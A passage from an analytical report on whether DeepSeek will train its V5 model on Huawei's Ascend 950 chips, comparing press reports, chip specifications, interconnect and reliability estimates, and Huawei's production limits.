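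On 3 November, STAR Market Daily cited several people in the industry in reporting that DeepSeek planned to train V5 on Huawei Ascend chips. TechNode summarised the report in English the next day (*DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Also on 4 November, the Taiwanese trade publication DigiTimes reported that the Ascend 950 would be V5's core training hardware and that training could begin in 2027 (Li, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, 2026).

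金融界's *DeepSeekV5被曝计划采用华为昇腾950训练，项目指向2027年落地* (2026), an AI-generated item published the day before the DigiTimes report, attributes the 2027 date to another Chinese outlet, 财闻, so the three reports may come from the same few people. The item also states that Ascend chips did only inference for the previous generation, which conflicts with Huawei's claim that they did some of V4's training.

### Inference or training

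The September reports seem to contradict each other. Bloomberg's source said DeepSeek had no current plan to train on the 950DT, while Liang was telling investors to expect training chips from Huawei within months.

They were probably both talking about the 950DT, one of two versions of the 950 on Huawei's roadmap. The other, the 950PR, is for reading prompts and making recommendations, and it came first. The 950DT was scheduled for the fourth quarter of 2026, when Liang expected his training chips.

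A difference in dates explains more, because Bloomberg's source described DeepSeek's intentions while Huawei was still testing its 950DT supernodes. After losing months to Ascend in 2025, DeepSeek had good reason to order the chips for inference, which it knew they could do, and decide about training after trying them. By November it may have decided to train on them, or people in the industry may have mistaken the trials for a decision. DeepSeek can use the same chips for either purpose, so ordering them for inference doesn't rule out training.

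The two uses also differ greatly in scale. DeepSeek trained V3 at about 386 trillion useful operations per second on each H800, roughly a fifth of that chip's 8-bit peak. If the 950DT, which peaks at 1,000 trillion, reaches the same fraction, a tenth of the reported order could repeat V4-Pro's pre-training in:

*9.7 × 10²⁴ ÷ (16,000 × 1.95 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.1 million seconds, or 36 days*

DeepSeek could therefore use nearly all of the 160,000 chips for inference and still train a large model on the rest. A source who knew about the order might honestly say it was for inference.

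The sources could also disagree. Only one of Bloomberg's sources ruled out training, and The Information's two sources were passing on what Liang had told potential investors. STAR Market Daily's sources work in the supply chain, where they could learn what DeepSeek buys more easily than what its researchers intend to run. A report about Huawei chips can also raise the share prices of companies that supply parts for them. There is good evidence that DeepSeek wants to train on Ascend, but weaker evidence that it has committed to trying this with V5.

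### What the Ascend 950 changes

The table compares the 910C with the chips in Huawei's roadmap, as listed in Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. The 910C's memory speed comes from the CloudMatrix384 paper, and its interconnect speed comes from Huawei's roadmap.

| Chip | Planned or actual release | Peak FP8 speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Interconnect (TB/s) |
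|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | No FP8 | 128 | 3.2 | 0.78 |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 1,000 | 128 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1,000 | 144 | 4 | 2 |
| Ascend 960 | 2027 | 2,000 | 288 | 9.6 | 2.2 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 4,000 | 288 | 14.4 | 4 |

The 950 series does arithmetic in FP8, and in a 4-bit format at twice the speed. Because of the FP8 support, DeepSeek's training software can run on the 950 without conversion to another number format, which removes a source of extra work and numerical errors. None of the Financial Times's sources had named number formats as the problem, however.

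The 950DT offers only a small gain in speed over the 910C. The 910C peaks at 752 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and the 950DT at 1,000 trillion in 8-bit. If the 950DT runs 16-bit arithmetic at half its 8-bit speed, as Nvidia's chips do, it is slower than the 910C for any operation that needs 16 bits. After months of tuning, the Shenzhen team got 257 trillion useful operations per second from a 910C. The 950DT would have to reach 26% of its 8-bit peak to match that, and DeepSeek reached only about 20% on the H800.

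**Memory.** The 950DT has 144 GB of memory, only an eighth more than the 910C. Whether software treats the chip as one device or two may matter more. Software apparently treats each 910C as two 64 GB devices, which is why the Shenzhen team had to slice V4-Pro's matrices. Like the 910C, the 950PR that Shan and Patel tested contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that make up the processor, but software treats it as a single 128 GB device. If the 950DT works the same way, V4-Pro would need fewer slices and less communication.

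Memory speed is the main difference between the two versions of the 950. When a chip reads a prompt, it processes many tokens at once and does a lot of arithmetic with each parameter it fetches. When it writes an answer, it fetches the parameters again for every token, so fast memory matters more. Training also constantly moves gradients and intermediate results in and out of memory. The 950PR's cheaper memory, half as fast as the 910C's, would slow training.

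**Interconnect.** This is the largest improvement, and it answers the complaint in 2025 about slow links between chips. Each 950 can exchange 2 TB of data per second with other chips, about two and a half times as much as a 910C, which Huawei rates at 784 GB per second. (The lower figure of 540 GB per second is for the link between the two dies inside each 910C.) For V4-Pro, *C* ÷ *B*, the ratio of arithmetic speed to link speed, should stay below 6,144 operations per byte. For the 950DT:

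*C ÷ B = 10¹⁵ ÷ (2 × 10¹²) = 500 operations per byte*

The 910C's ratio of about 960 is also well within the limit, but the 950DT gives DeepSeek about twice as much margin if links run below their rated speed.

The fast links also connect more chips, with up to 8,192 in an Atlas 950 supernode compared with 384 in a CloudMatrix384, according to 电脑商情在线. If training used the same share of peak 8-bit throughput as V3's did, one 8,192-chip supernode could pre-train V4-Pro in 70 days without sending any traffic over a slower outside network. A 910C cluster of similar size would have to pool its gradients across more than twenty CloudMatrix384 supernodes.

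For larger jobs, Huawei uses a single protocol, UnifiedBus, both within and between cabinets. Nvidia uses NVLink within cabinets and InfiniBand between them, so data has to change format when it moves from one to the other. According to 虎嗅's *华为发布Peerium计算架构与灵衢总线* (2026), Huawei puts the delay between its two networks at about 150 nanoseconds, a tenth of the usual conversion delay, and the speed between cabinets at up to 800 GB per second. If each chip gets that speed, the ratio between cabinets is 1,250, still well below V4-Pro's limit. These are Huawei's own figures for a system it had only begun to deploy.

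**Stability.** The table doesn't cover the complaint that Huawei's chips were unstable, and Huawei's plans make reliability more important. If each chip averaged five years between failures, about as long as the H100s in Meta's Llama 3 cluster, a job on 8,192 chips would stop about every five hours. A job on all 160,000 would stop every 16 minutes. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, told reporters in September that the 950DT had performed very well in training tests, but he gave no failure rates (华尔街见闻's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达* (2026)). He also said that Huawei was deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 chips. If Huawei publishes how long training jobs run on that cluster without interruption, outsiders will be able to assess the chips' stability for the first time.

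The complaint about software depends less on the chip. DeepSeek's September release supplies kernels that the company lacked in 2025. At the same briefing, Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon, argued that new compiler languages were closing the gap with CUDA and said that leading laboratories cared less about CUDA than they had two years before.

### How many chips Huawei can make

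Xu said volume deliveries of 950DT supernodes would begin at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, which is at or just after the end of the period given in Huawei's roadmap. He expected many companies to train on them from 2027, and said demand was no longer the limit because Huawei was selling every chip it could make.

The tightest constraint is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor. Without it, the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. One of Bloomberg's sources said that shortages of such components would limit production of the 950DT to hundreds of thousands in 2026. If the total is 300,000, DeepSeek's order alone equals more than half of it. Huawei also has other customers and wants to export small quantities, so the sources expected DeepSeek's order to take more than a year to fill.

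Epoch AI also considers HBM the key bottleneck. It estimates that Huawei's chips will have less than 4% of the total computing power of those Nvidia produces in the same year, and that China's growing domestic production will not close the gap by 2030. It rates the Ascend 950 at about half an H100, a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The roadmap's figures imply the same ratio, since the H100 peaks at nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as powerful as Huawei's within a year, once Nvidia's next products are out.

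Chinese manufacturing technology is a second limit, and Xu acknowledged that it still holds back Huawei's individual chips. Shan and Patel found many variants of the 950 with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory, which they attribute partly to defects. Only a fraction of the processors and memory stacks meet the full specification, so Huawei pairs weaker memory with weaker processors and sells the result as a lower grade. This saves parts that it would otherwise throw away, but it doesn't help a large training run as much, because a synchronised job runs only as fast as its slowest chip and the operator needs thousands of chips of the same grade.

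Demand for chips will grow faster than production. Liao expected six or seven Chinese laboratories to train models of 10 trillion to 40 trillion parameters within two years, and Huawei considers a cluster of about 200,000 chips necessary for such work. Six clusters of that size would need 1.2 million chips, which is several years of production at the 2026 rate. Xu expected the supply of AI chips to catch up with demand in about 2029 worldwide, and perhaps later in China.

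### A passing failure or a lack of alternatives

The 2025 failure could have been due to timing, because Huawei had other urgent work while DeepSeek was trying to train R2. *昇腾崛起*, a book by the media scholar Fang Xingdong that 东方财富网 cites, describes how the two companies installed more than 3,000 Ascend chips over the Lunar New Year holiday to serve V3 and R1. In a speech that September, Huawei (2025) said that its AI research teams had worked until the end of April to help the 910B and 910C keep up with demand for inference. DeepSeek wanted to release R2 in May. Huawei sent engineers to help with the training, but they worked on an older chip, without the libraries that now exist, while many of their colleagues were busy with other work.

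Later results support this explanation. China Telecom has pre-trained a competitive model on the 910C, and the Shenzhen team nearly tripled V4-Pro's training speed on it. If the older chip can do this with better software, a newer one with FP8 and faster links should do more. The argument is weakest on reliability, because none of the developers has published enough to show whether the chips can sustain a long training run.

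The scarcity of Nvidia chips, rather than better chips from Huawei, explains why DeepSeek would choose Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that 160,000 Ascend 950s equal about 80,000 H100s, four times the computing power that Liang said DeepSeek had in May. DeepSeek has no obvious way to get that much from Nvidia. The Chinese and American governments both restrict H200 imports, smuggling is risky at this scale, and since November American rules have also limited large rentals abroad. Shan and Patel write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". They expect it to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027, partly because of pressure from inside and outside China to build a fully domestic ecosystem.

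The policy motive is harder to separate from the commercial one. In 2025, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after a bad result on Ascend, despite official encouragement to use Huawei's chips. The scarcity of Nvidia chips probably matters more now than that encouragement. When Nvidia chips were available, a run that took three times as long on Ascend was a reason to switch. If the alternative in 2027 is a much smaller Nvidia cluster, DeepSeek could accept slow Ascend chips as long as it has enough of them and the run finishes.
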